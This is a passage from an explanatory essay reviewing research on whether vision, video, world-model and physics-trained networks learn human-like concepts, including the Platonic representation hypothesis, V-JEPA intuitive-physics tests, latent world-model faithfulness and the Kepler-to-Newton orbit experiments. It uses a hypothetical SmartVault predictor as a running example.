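or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, an observed score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.3 becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.

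Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with scale. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It doesn't contradict the Platonic one, since two models with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours. They also caution that similarity has no natural scale, so their results can show only whether there is evidence of convergence.

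*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, uses these findings to argue that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. This worry is reasonable for the CKA trend but less convincing for shared neighbours, because accidental matches of this kind would also appear among the shuffled pairs.

The same problem affects comparisons between models and human brains. If the world imposes one representation on every capable learner, models and brains should converge too. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis. In most of these studies, researchers predicted brain activity from a language model's internal activity, and larger models often gave better predictions. But in one of them, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained models of the same width, and the advantage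 of larger models shrank or reversed.

### What happens in a larger collection

Gröger and colleagues used the same small collection as Huh and colleagues. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether image and language models would still share neighbours in a larger one. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. On the original 1,024 pairs, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours was 0.135, about 14 times chance. When they kept the same 1,024 items as starting points but looked for their neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap fell to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

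Two models can agree on nearest neighbours in a small gallery because it contains few similar items. If the gallery has only one other car, that car will probably be the nearest neighbour of a car in both models. With thousands of cars, the models may produce different but sensible matches, such as a car photographed in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

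To check whether larger galleries simply make it harder to score well, Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that process the same kind of data, with galleries of up to a million items. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59–62% of the time at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35–45% of the time. Across the tests, scores for two models of the same kind fell by half at most, while the score for a picture and its caption fell about fiftyfold. Models that learn from similar data therefore seem to agree in detail. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also reports convergence among models that predict the same visual environment, within limits set by their architecture.

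When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, which means 150,000 neighbours in the largest gallery, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA stayed about the same at every gallery size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was agreement about fairly broad groups. Koepke and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller tests that compared text with video and with sound.

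### Is a tiny overlap still impressive?

One defence of the Platonic hypothesis is that even 0.008 is far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance in the gallery of 15 million, but that figure fits a gallery of one million. With 15 million items, chance is 10 ÷ 15,000,000, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, which makes the defence look even stronger.

Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance with an overlap of about 1% indicates partial agreement rather than convergence. A made-up example supports this. Suppose two models sort the 15 million items into the same 12,000 categories of 1,250 items each, then choose each item's ten neighbours at random from its category. Their expected overlap is 10 ÷ 1,250 = 0.008, which is 12,000 times chance, even though they agree on nothing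 finer than the categories.

This example also shows that "coarse" agreement can still be fairly detailed, since twelve thousand categories would be enough to separate poodles from dalmatians. The real models probably agree on less than that, because most of the matches Koepke and colleagues examined in the larger galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

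### Better language models and longer captions

Huh and colleagues predicted that the representations of image and language models would match more closely as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. On the 1,024 pairs, the older models clearly showed the predicted trend. In a gallery of a million items, the trend disappeared when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but returned when it used the nearest 1%.

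Whether the trend continues for newer models depends on how researchers measure ability. It partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense. On tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and logic, the newer models' match with DINOv2 levelled off, and the old trend line predicted their match scores worse than their average would have. Each comparison kept the image model fixed. The result was the same for all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues left the case where image and language models improve together to future work.

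The overlap might also be low because Wikipedia captions are often short, and a language model can't infer a car's pose from a caption that doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models write new descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures. The overlap was higher with these descriptions, but it still fell as the gallery grew. In a separate experiment on ImageNet pictures, agreement stopped improving once the descriptions reached 100–250 words.

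For the ImageNet pictures, Koepke and colleagues also ranked all pairs of pictures from most to least similar according to each model, then correlated the rankings from different models. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 had a correlation of about 0.82. The correlation between image models and language models was only 51–58% of the correlation among image models. Most of the agreement came from the broadest differences between pictures. When the researchers kept only the three directions along which each representation varied most, the correlation was 0.75, and adding the remaining detail reduced it to 0.55. Models of the same kind represented this detail similarly, so it was not noise.

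With long descriptions, image models and language models share some structure even within a single ImageNet class. When ranking pairs of pictures from the same class, they agreed 77–85% as much as image models agreed with each other. The figure was about 84% for the average positions of whole classes. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that all the disagreement is about fine detail.

These experiments suggest that a network does not need text to learn broad categories, because DINOv2 learned many that match a language model's. They don't show why the categories match. Koepke and colleagues point out that internet pictures and text overlap, so some of the match may come from what people choose to photograph and write about. The finer arrangement of a language model's concepts could still come from text, since the image models arrange the same things differently.

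### Are other models moving towards language?

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on other kinds of data converge towards the representations of language models, rather than the two meeting halfway. They compared 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in space. If they are right, a predictor trained on camera footage might acquire something like the structure of human language simply by becoming more capable.

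The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the same in both directions, so Zhang and colleagues used a round-trip test, which can give a different score in each direction. They start with a picture and find the ten captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. For each of these captions, they take the matching picture and find the ten pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. The test succeeds if the original picture is among the pictures found. They then repeat the test with the vision model first.

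Trips that began with the language model succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% for trips that began with the vision model. The gap is small but consistent, going in the same direction in 83% of the 638 model pairs. Language models also agreed with one another more than vision models did, and point-cloud models agreed least.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to density. Language models pack items more tightly at the layers where the match is best, which makes matching in the return direction easier. In tests with artificial data, a difference in density alone was enough to produce a gap. This weakens the case that other models are converging on language, because the gap could arise from tighter packing even if vision models weren't converging on anything. The gap also did not grow with model size. Point-cloud models had a larger gap with vision models (0.046) than with language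 models (0.030), which is odd if all other models are converging on language.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only three kinds of data, that their explanation in terms of compression is not a proof, and that they did not follow models during training. Without following training, the study can't show representations moving in any direction. Eight of the 58 models, including all the versions of CLIP, had learned from more than one kind of data. The study treats these as exceptions, and the gap does not depend on them.

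### Which side is closer to human categories?

Where image models and language models differ, the language models aren't necessarily closer to people. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) compared human taxonomies with the separate image and text networks of 13 models, including CLIP and SigLIP.

For each class, such as "deer", the researchers averaged a network's representations of many examples. They then repeatedly merged the two most similar classes or groups until they had a single tree. They compared the tree with three large databases in which people have sorted things into categories and subcategories. One tree built from SigLIP's representations of images grouped birds with deer, which doesn't match zoological classification, though both often appear in photographs against grass and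 trees.

Trees from the text networks matched the human taxonomies better, but only by an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard deviation 0.032). The image networks were 22 percentage points better at telling the classes apart. Schwalbe and colleagues also found that trees from models that classified more accurately tended to fit human taxonomies less well.

The small difference is weak evidence that text makes a model's categories more human. In each model, the image and text networks had trained together on captioned pictures, so the image network had already learned from language. The text networks may also have had an easier task, because a written description of a deer can mention that it is a mammal. Comparing DINOv2 with a model trained only on text would be more informative, and the gap might be larger.

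### What coarse agreement is enough for

Suppose a developer wants to use the SmartVault's camera predictor to tell whether there is a person in the room. Scenes with people differ in many ways from scenes without them, and both image models and language models tend to represent such broad groups separately. The developer could reasonably expect to find the distinction in the predictor and connect it to the word "person" with a modest number of labelled examples. Some researchers have matched pictures to words without any paired examples, at least for small sets of categories.

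Finer questions are harder, but a low overlap between two models' neighbours doesn't prove that either model lacks the information. Imagine that an image model and a language model both represent each car with two numbers, one for pose and one for make. The image model gives pose ten times as much weight as make, and the language model gives make ten times as much weight as pose. Each car will have very different neighbours in the two models, but a simple probe could read both numbers from either one. Neighbour counts measure which properties are most prominent in a model, and a developer may be able to recover the others.

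To recover finer distinctions, the developer has to know what to look for and have reliable labels. On camera, a diamond in the morning may look more like a glass copy in the same light than like itself at night. The predictor's broad groups won't separate the diamond from the copy, and if someone swaps one for the other, people can reliably label the swap only if they have noticed it.

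## Do models trained on video and robot experience represent objects and physical laws?

DINOv2 and the other image models learned from still photographs, which don't show how objects move or change over time. The SmartVault's predictor has to forecast what the camera will show after a series of actions, such as those in a theft. Models trained on video or on a robot's experience come closest to doing this. If predicting the world well requires the concept of a lasting, solid object, these models should have it.

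### What the models learn to predict

Some video models predict pixels. VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in the pixels of a video after most of its patches are hidden. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora also produce pixels, often by starting with noise and removing it in steps. A model trained this way has to account for many details that hardly matter, such as the position of every leaf in the background.

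V-JEPA, a model from Meta, predicts an internal summary of the hidden part instead. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers. A second network uses these to predict the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the hidden part. Training minimises

error = |g(f(visible part)) − f′(hidden part)|,

where f is the encoder, f′ is its slowly updated copy and g is the second network. Nobody tells the encoder what to put in the summary, so it can drop the leaves and keep whatever is predictable. The drawback, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, is that V-JEPA produces no pictures for a researcher to check. If the SmartVault used such a model, people would not even have a predicted video to judge.

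A third group of models predicts the effects of actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes their usual parts: an encoder that compresses the agent's observations into an internal state, and a dynamics model that predicts how that state will change. Many also have a decoder that turns internal states back into observations. An agent can use the model to test actions before taking them, much as the SmartVault's system searches through action sequences.

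DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards but doesn't reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next internal state.

### Tests with impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA. As a video played, they compared the model's prediction for the next frames with the summary it computed from the actual frames, and called the distance between the two "surprise". Each test used two videos, identical except that one broke a physical rule. The model passed if its surprise was higher for that one, so guessing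 would pass 50% of the tests.

V-JEPA passed 98% of the tests in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, three collections it had not trained on. VideoMAE-v2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than networks with random weights. The comparison with Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words, is loose because Garrido and colleagues had to ask them which video was impossible instead of measuring their surprise.

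A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, replayed many times, still scored more than 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. This is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the model learned to predict that objects don't vanish without being given a concept of an object, either in words or in its design.

V-JEPA did not learn every part of our concept of an object, though. On IntPhys, a smaller version scored 86% on tests of whether objects continue to exist and 84% on whether they keep their shape, against about 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether objects need support, but it did not clearly beat untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. It did better than untrained networks on gravity in GRASP but not in InfLevel-lab.

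Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate is mainly responsible. They also mention that collisions may be rare in the training videos and that V-JEPA only receives video and cannot act. They would like the same tests run on models trained on video of what infants see.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. They built each scene as a set of four videos, so that the same ending is possible in one video and impossible in another. For example, a silver ball can keep rolling straight if its path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way. A model therefore can't pass by learning that certain endings look odd.

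People judged 96.4% of the main set correctly. The best model, V-JEPA 2, a larger successor to V-JEPA, scored 57.5%. V-JEPA itself scored 53.8%, compared with 98.3% on the original IntPhys. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. V-JEPA also handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so its errors may come from short memory rather than from lacking a concept of hidden objects. Still, a concept that works only in simple scenes wouldn't help much in a real vault.

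Measuring surprise has a more basic limitation as a way to find a predictor's latent knowledge. In a well-hidden theft, the camera shows a diamond the whole time, so the footage breaks no physical rule. A predictor that has detected the theft will predict this footage correctly, and its surprise will be low. The test can show that a model normally predicts that objects persist, but we can't use it to find out where the diamond is now.

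### Motion inside video models

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for physical concepts directly in models' activity by training probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They first trained the probes to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe performance was near chance in the early layers and rose sharply to about 85–95% about a third of the way through the network.

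The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, even though the surprise test had found almost no sign that it registered impossible events. Unlike the surprise test, the probes learned from labelled examples. The model's activity apparently contains information about impossible events that its pixel predictions barely reflect, so a developer who judged it by those predictions would underestimate what it represents.

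However, the probes may be detecting something simpler than a concept of lasting objects. Joseph and colleagues trained other probes to tell normal videos from ones with shuffled frames, and these probes became accurate at about the same depth in the model. Both sets of probes could be responding to any break in the flow of a video.

For a finer test, the researchers simulated a ball rolling in a straight line, so they knew its speed, direction and acceleration exactly. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from a third of the way through the model, where they explained up to 97% of the variation in direction.

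Direction was spread widely through the network. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for it, deleted the part of the activity that the probe used, trained another on what was left, and so on. They needed 40 to 50 rounds before the probes failed. They also tried to change the direction that the probes read. Adjusting the activity along one probe's axis left the reading more than 80° from the target, while adjusting all the axes together brought it within half a degree. (This changed what the probes read, and doesn't tell us whether the model would have predicted a different path for the ball.)

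Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models don't work like a physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game. A physics engine stores each quantity in one compact variable and reuses it in every calculation. One reason they give is that probes for direction and probes for impossible events used almost unrelated parts of the models' activity. I find this reason weaker than the others, because a physics engine that recorded impossible events would also store that record separately from a ball's direction.

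The researchers also disrupted the parts of the network that compare patches close together in space and time. The probes for direction and for impossible events both became less accurate, while classification of still pictures hardly changed. But a large drop in one probe's accuracy didn't always come with a large drop in the other's. One version of the disruption reduced accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 52%, about chance, but left direction fairly easy to read. Another made direction almost unreadable and left accuracy on impossible events at 62%.

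People may not work like a physics engine either. Joseph and colleagues point out that in the brains of monkeys and other primates, many cells together represent the direction of motion, in a similar circular arrangement. The result is fairly encouraging for someone who wants to build a reporter, because a simple probe can read "moving left" even though no single unit in the model stands for it.

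These findings may not carry over to video generators, which compute their output over many steps. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) extends the probing to one such generator. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) moves from probing VideoMAE to intervening on its activity.

### Realistic videos of impossible events

Video generators produce one particular future, so their errors are easier to see. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each generator received the first three seconds, or a single frame if it could not use more, and produced the next five seconds. The researchers compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated video and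 in the real one. They filmed each experiment twice and set the scale so that the second recording would score 100.

The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora had the lowest score, 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and one of Sora's, it identified the generated one only 55.6% of the time. Another generator, Runway Gen 3, was given a video of a burning match being lowered into water. Each frame of its continuation looked fine, but it added a candle, which the match then lit.

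When the video model Lumiere was given a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. Sceptics would expect this, because they argue that a generator can make realistic videos by reproducing common patterns from its training data, without having learned any physical law. Motamed and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues in support of this view, but they also report evidence from simulated data that video models can learn specific laws from enough examples. Another video model, VideoPoet, accurately predicted how paint would smear on glass.

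The scores depend partly on language, because all the generators except Stable Video Diffusion accept a written description of the scene. Most of them are therefore not clean examples of predictors without text. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the test's 198 videos had unclear descriptions, including a few that were factually wrong, and that 59 videos showed movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems, changed the scoring and tested six newer generators. The generator that had ranked first fell to third, and the one that had ranked fourth fell to last.

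The ranking of individual generators is therefore unreliable. Sora also lost points for cutting between camera angles, which has more to do with following instructions than with physics. But the candle and the match still show that a video can look realistic but get the physics wrong. This matters in the SmartVault, where people choose between plans by how the predicted video looks.

### What would make a world model faithful?

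In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied models that predict the effects of actions to find out whether a model that controls something well has also learned how it works.

Suppose the true state of the world is s, and an action a changes it to F(s, a). The model never sees s. It sees pictures and encodes them as an internal state r(s), and its dynamics model G predicts the next internal state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model faithful if it meets two conditions:

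- **Matching dynamics:** G(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a)) for every state and action. Predicting internally gives the same result as acting in the world and then looking.
- **No lost information:** different true states always have different internal states. Without this condition, a model that represented every situation identically would count as a perfect predictor.

A faithful model doesn't have to use human variables. Its encoder could mix position and velocity together in any reversible way.

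To measure the first condition, the researchers gave the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and let it predict H steps ahead without seeing any more pictures. They compared its prediction with the internal state that the encoder computed from the real pictures. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is

LRC(H) = 1 − (squared error of the prediction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average).

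A perfect model scores 100%, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0%. For the second condition, the researchers trained probes to read positions and velocities from the model's internal state.

Researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained one version of each model on images and another on the true state, which already contains the variables humans use to describe the system.

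The probes read positions well, with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, and velocities less well, with errors of 3–22%. These figures are percentages of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100% would mean the probe had found nothing useful. Models trained on pictures had much larger velocity errors than those given the true state. A single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and when the researchers gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM only one frame at a time, the velocity error rose to about 130%.

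The table gives the results for the pole on the cart, with predictions ten steps ahead, a fraction of a second.

| Model | LRC, given true states | LRC, given pictures | Velocity error, given true states | Velocity error, given pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned to solve their tasks from pictures even though their internal predictions soon went wrong. On the cart task, LeWM's predictions from pictures were much better, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it was given the true state. With the true state, it also predicted almost perfectly even thirty steps ahead. This was the only clear case of a model that both predicted accurately and succeeded at its task, and it had received the human variables as input.

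Missing velocities explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with the pictures, its LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed.

In another experiment, the researchers gave LeWM no pictures, only the five numbers that describe the cart and pole, mixed together with a reversible formula that lost no information. LeWM could still do the task after one layer of mixing, but with two or three its predictions got worse and it failed. So a learner can have all the information it needs to work out a convenient set of variables and still not use it well.

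### Why good control is weak evidence

A controller can succeed with a poor model of the world because it keeps getting new observations. If the pole is further left than predicted, the controller can correct for this after the next image. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the training objectives of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 allow shortcuts that work only for the task, or that the parts that choose actions contain their own predictive information. Similarly, a vault system could protect a diamond for years by locking the doors whenever anything moved, without representing the diamond.

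The researchers also showed that probes and rewards can each miss a fault. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and added random errors to it. Errors in how the state changed lowered the reward, but probes still read the state perfectly. With errors in the encoding, the probes and the reward could both look good while LRC collapsed.

The controllers may predict better than the LRC tests suggest, because the tests used random actions and a controller's predictions may be more accurate in the situations it usually creates for itself. The tasks were also simple and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such models fail in the same way.

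### Robots with and without language

A policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses its actions. Some developers build a policy on top of a language model and then train it on a robot's experience. If a probe finds the concept of a cup inside such a policy, the concept may have come from text, so the result can't show whether experience alone would have produced it.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 provide a better test, because the versions that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained had no language. In the versions trained on pictures, a probe can read the position of a cart or the angle of a joint from the model's internal states. But the robots were simulated and had two joints at most, and a joint angle is very different from a concept like "fake" or "stolen". V-JEPA 2, which also learned from video, can plan how a real robot should handle objects without training on the particular task.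 Joseph and colleagues probed the model, and their results suggest that it has information about motion that it can use to plan, though they did not test it on a robot.

Developers could also build human concepts in from the start. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) did this for simple grid games. The researchers wrote down the concepts, such as "wall", "door" and "lava", along with the rules for how each one changes, and trained a network only to recognise them in pictures. The resulting model tracked these concepts much more accurately than LeWM did, even over long predictions. But the method requires a complete set of rules for the environment, which nobody has for a real building. A model built this way also couldn't represent a theft that depends on a fact about transistors for which nobody has written a rule.

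## Do models trained on scientific measurements recover the scientists' variables?

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a vault predictor ought to contain, but physicists know which variables and equations describe a pendulum or a planet's motion. Researchers can therefore train a network on measurements alone and check what it learned against the known physics.

### Four numbers for a double pendulum

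A double pendulum is one arm hanging from the end of another. It moves chaotically, but four numbers fix its state at any moment: the angles of the two arms, θ₁ and θ₂, and the rates at which those angles change, ω₁ and ω₂.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used two neural networks to look for such variables in video. The first learned to predict the video using a large internal description, and the researchers estimated how many independent numbers that description needed. The second compressed the description to that many numbers. They used two steps because an ordinary network became too difficult to train when forced to describe each frame with fewer and fewer numbers. They ended up with four numbers for a double pendulum with rigid arms and six for one with elastic arms, and could still predict future frames accurately from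 them.

The number of variables was right, but people could not always say what the variables were. Prediction alone gives a network no reason to choose the ones with names. Suppose the arms are at 30° and 10° and are turning at 50° and −20° per second. A network could store these four mixtures instead:

- z₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ = 40
- z₂ = θ₁ − θ₂ = 20
- z₃ = ω₁ + 2θ₁ = 110
- z₄ = ω₂ + θ₂² = 80

The mixtures lose no information: (z₁ + z₂)/2 gives θ₁, (z₁ − z₂)/2 gives θ₂, and the two speeds can then be calculated. Predictions from the mixtures can therefore be exactly as good as predictions from the angles and speeds. A linear probe could read both angles and ω₁ from the mixtures, but not ω₂, because recovering ω₂ requires squaring.

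Later work suggests that the original method's variables were messier than this. According to *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), they jump abruptly during a video. The same paper reports that the original method estimates 3.52 variables for the double pendulum and 4.46 for an elastic pendulum that needs six. The paper's own method estimates 4.02 and 6.00, and its variables change continuously. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also finds that the space of variables is "highly disorganized" unless training includes extra constraints, and it adds constraints that make the space smooth. Requiring smoothness rules out many strange descriptions, but not the four mixtures above, which change as smoothly as the angles do.

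### Angles seen from the Sun

An earlier network, SciNet, did find variables that people recognise. Iten, Metger and colleagues modelled it on the way a physicist reasons (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2018). The network compresses observations into a few numbers, then must answer questions using only those numbers.

In one experiment, the neural network SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict how they would change, without being given Copernicus's Sun-centered model of the solar system. These angles are awkward to work with because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards when seen from Earth. The review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) reports that two of SciNet's internal neurons came to store the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, and that its predictions were off by less than 0.4%.

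The design helped, though, because *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) notes that Iten and colleagues assumed the hidden quantities change uniformly over time. The angles of both planets seen from the Sun grow at a nearly steady rate. The angles seen from Earth don't, so the assumption excludes the Earth-centred description before training begins. It still allows mixtures of the Sun-centred angles, because the sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily. The 2024 paper used the same physical set-up, and its network stored linear combinations of the two Sun-centred angles, which a simple probe could still separate.

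### Orbits without gravity

SciNet's internal representation was limited to a few numbers. Larger, general-purpose networks aren't limited so tightly, and they can predict the motion of planets very well without using the textbook variables.

Kepler could work out where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton explained the orbit by a force, and the same force law also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would get as far as Newton:

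1. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals.
2. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated the bins like words, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.
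3. They trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system.
4. They compared its outputs at the remaining points with the true forces. The match was poor.
5. They repeated the further training with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the outputs followed.

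Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. It returned a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. When the researchers trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

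Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test, training a fresh copy of the transformer on each of 100 small made-up tasks whose answers depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer organised orbits by these variables, it should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. It often gave different answers for these, and also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states. The researchers conclude that it had learned rules of thumb that work for particular tasks.

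A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions give the transformer almost no way to work out m₁. This could explain part of the failure on the strength of the force, but not the poor results in our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, both of which visibly move. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ, which is still wrong.

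### A network with a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three assumptions that the transformer lacked but a designer can build in.

A network should represent nearby places similarly. Vafa and colleagues divided coordinates into bins and treated each bin as a word, so bins 3,000 and 3,001 began as unrelated symbols and the transformer had to learn that they were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the bins' internal codes explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can hardly represent a force that depends on distance if it represents distances wrongly. Using fewer bins helps, as does using the coordinates themselves.

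Predictions should also stay stable. With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

These two changes made the predictions accurate, but forces still did not appear as clearly as they should. For that, the researchers had to limit how far back the network could see. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

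next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for each kind of quantity, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the network could see | Probes for the force | Probes for the shape of the ellipse |
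|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a long memory fitted an ellipse to many points, as Kepler did, while the one with a short memory used forces, as Newton did. Both used human concepts, but a researcher who had probed only for forces would have judged the first network a partial failure. That network also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

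The result doesn't quite answer Vafa and colleagues, because all the simulated planets orbited the same sun. The force per unit of mass therefore depended only on position, and the network never had to account for different stars.

### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), argues that the test was at fault. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to predict the force, leaving the transformer unchanged. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, even in solar systems unlike those in the transformer's training data. For the same kind of probe trained on the raw positions, the correlation was only 0.45. When the researchers further trained the whole transformer, as in Vafa and colleagues' test, it was 0.05.

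Internò and colleagues also found that, after the further training, parts of the network that had tracked a planet's speed and its distance from the star did so less well, while information about mass survived. The star had the same mass in every example used for this training, and the researchers think such narrow data pushed the transformer towards shortcuts.

Further training can also overstate what a network had already learned. None of the networks tested on simulated supernovae predicted them well, and linear probes for the gas's energy found almost nothing. After further training, the correlation for energy rose to 0.71, evidently because the network had learned about energy during that training.

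Some of the positive results in the same paper are weak evidence. In a simulation of turbulent gas, symbolic regression on the probe's output gave energy ≈ 1.48 × pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so this is little evidence of what the network had discovered. For the orbits, the formula contained the correct 1/r² but also an extra term, and the probe's average error was about 25%.

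The two sides partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the transformer contains information about the force and that this information is fairly easy to read. Vafa and colleagues show that the transformer doesn't build on it when learning a related task from a few examples. Similarly, a reporter trained on a vault predictor might fail because the predictor lacks the concept or because training the reporter altered the predictor. Developers can at least rule out the second possibility by leaving the predictor unchanged.

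### Storms inside a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from about 40 years of global weather records. It receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Scientists chose the variables in the records, such as wind and pressure, but the records don't mark which patches of wind and low pressure are cyclones.

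MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a middle layer of GraphCast. One feature was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the cyclones that people had marked. This feature scored 0.48, and the best single neuron scored 0.01.

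They then changed the feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida (2021). Strengthening it produced a stronger hurricane and weakening it produced a weaker one, so the forecast does depend on the feature. For moderate changes, the winds around the eye still matched the pressure difference, as physics requires. The largest increase made the storm grow without limit.

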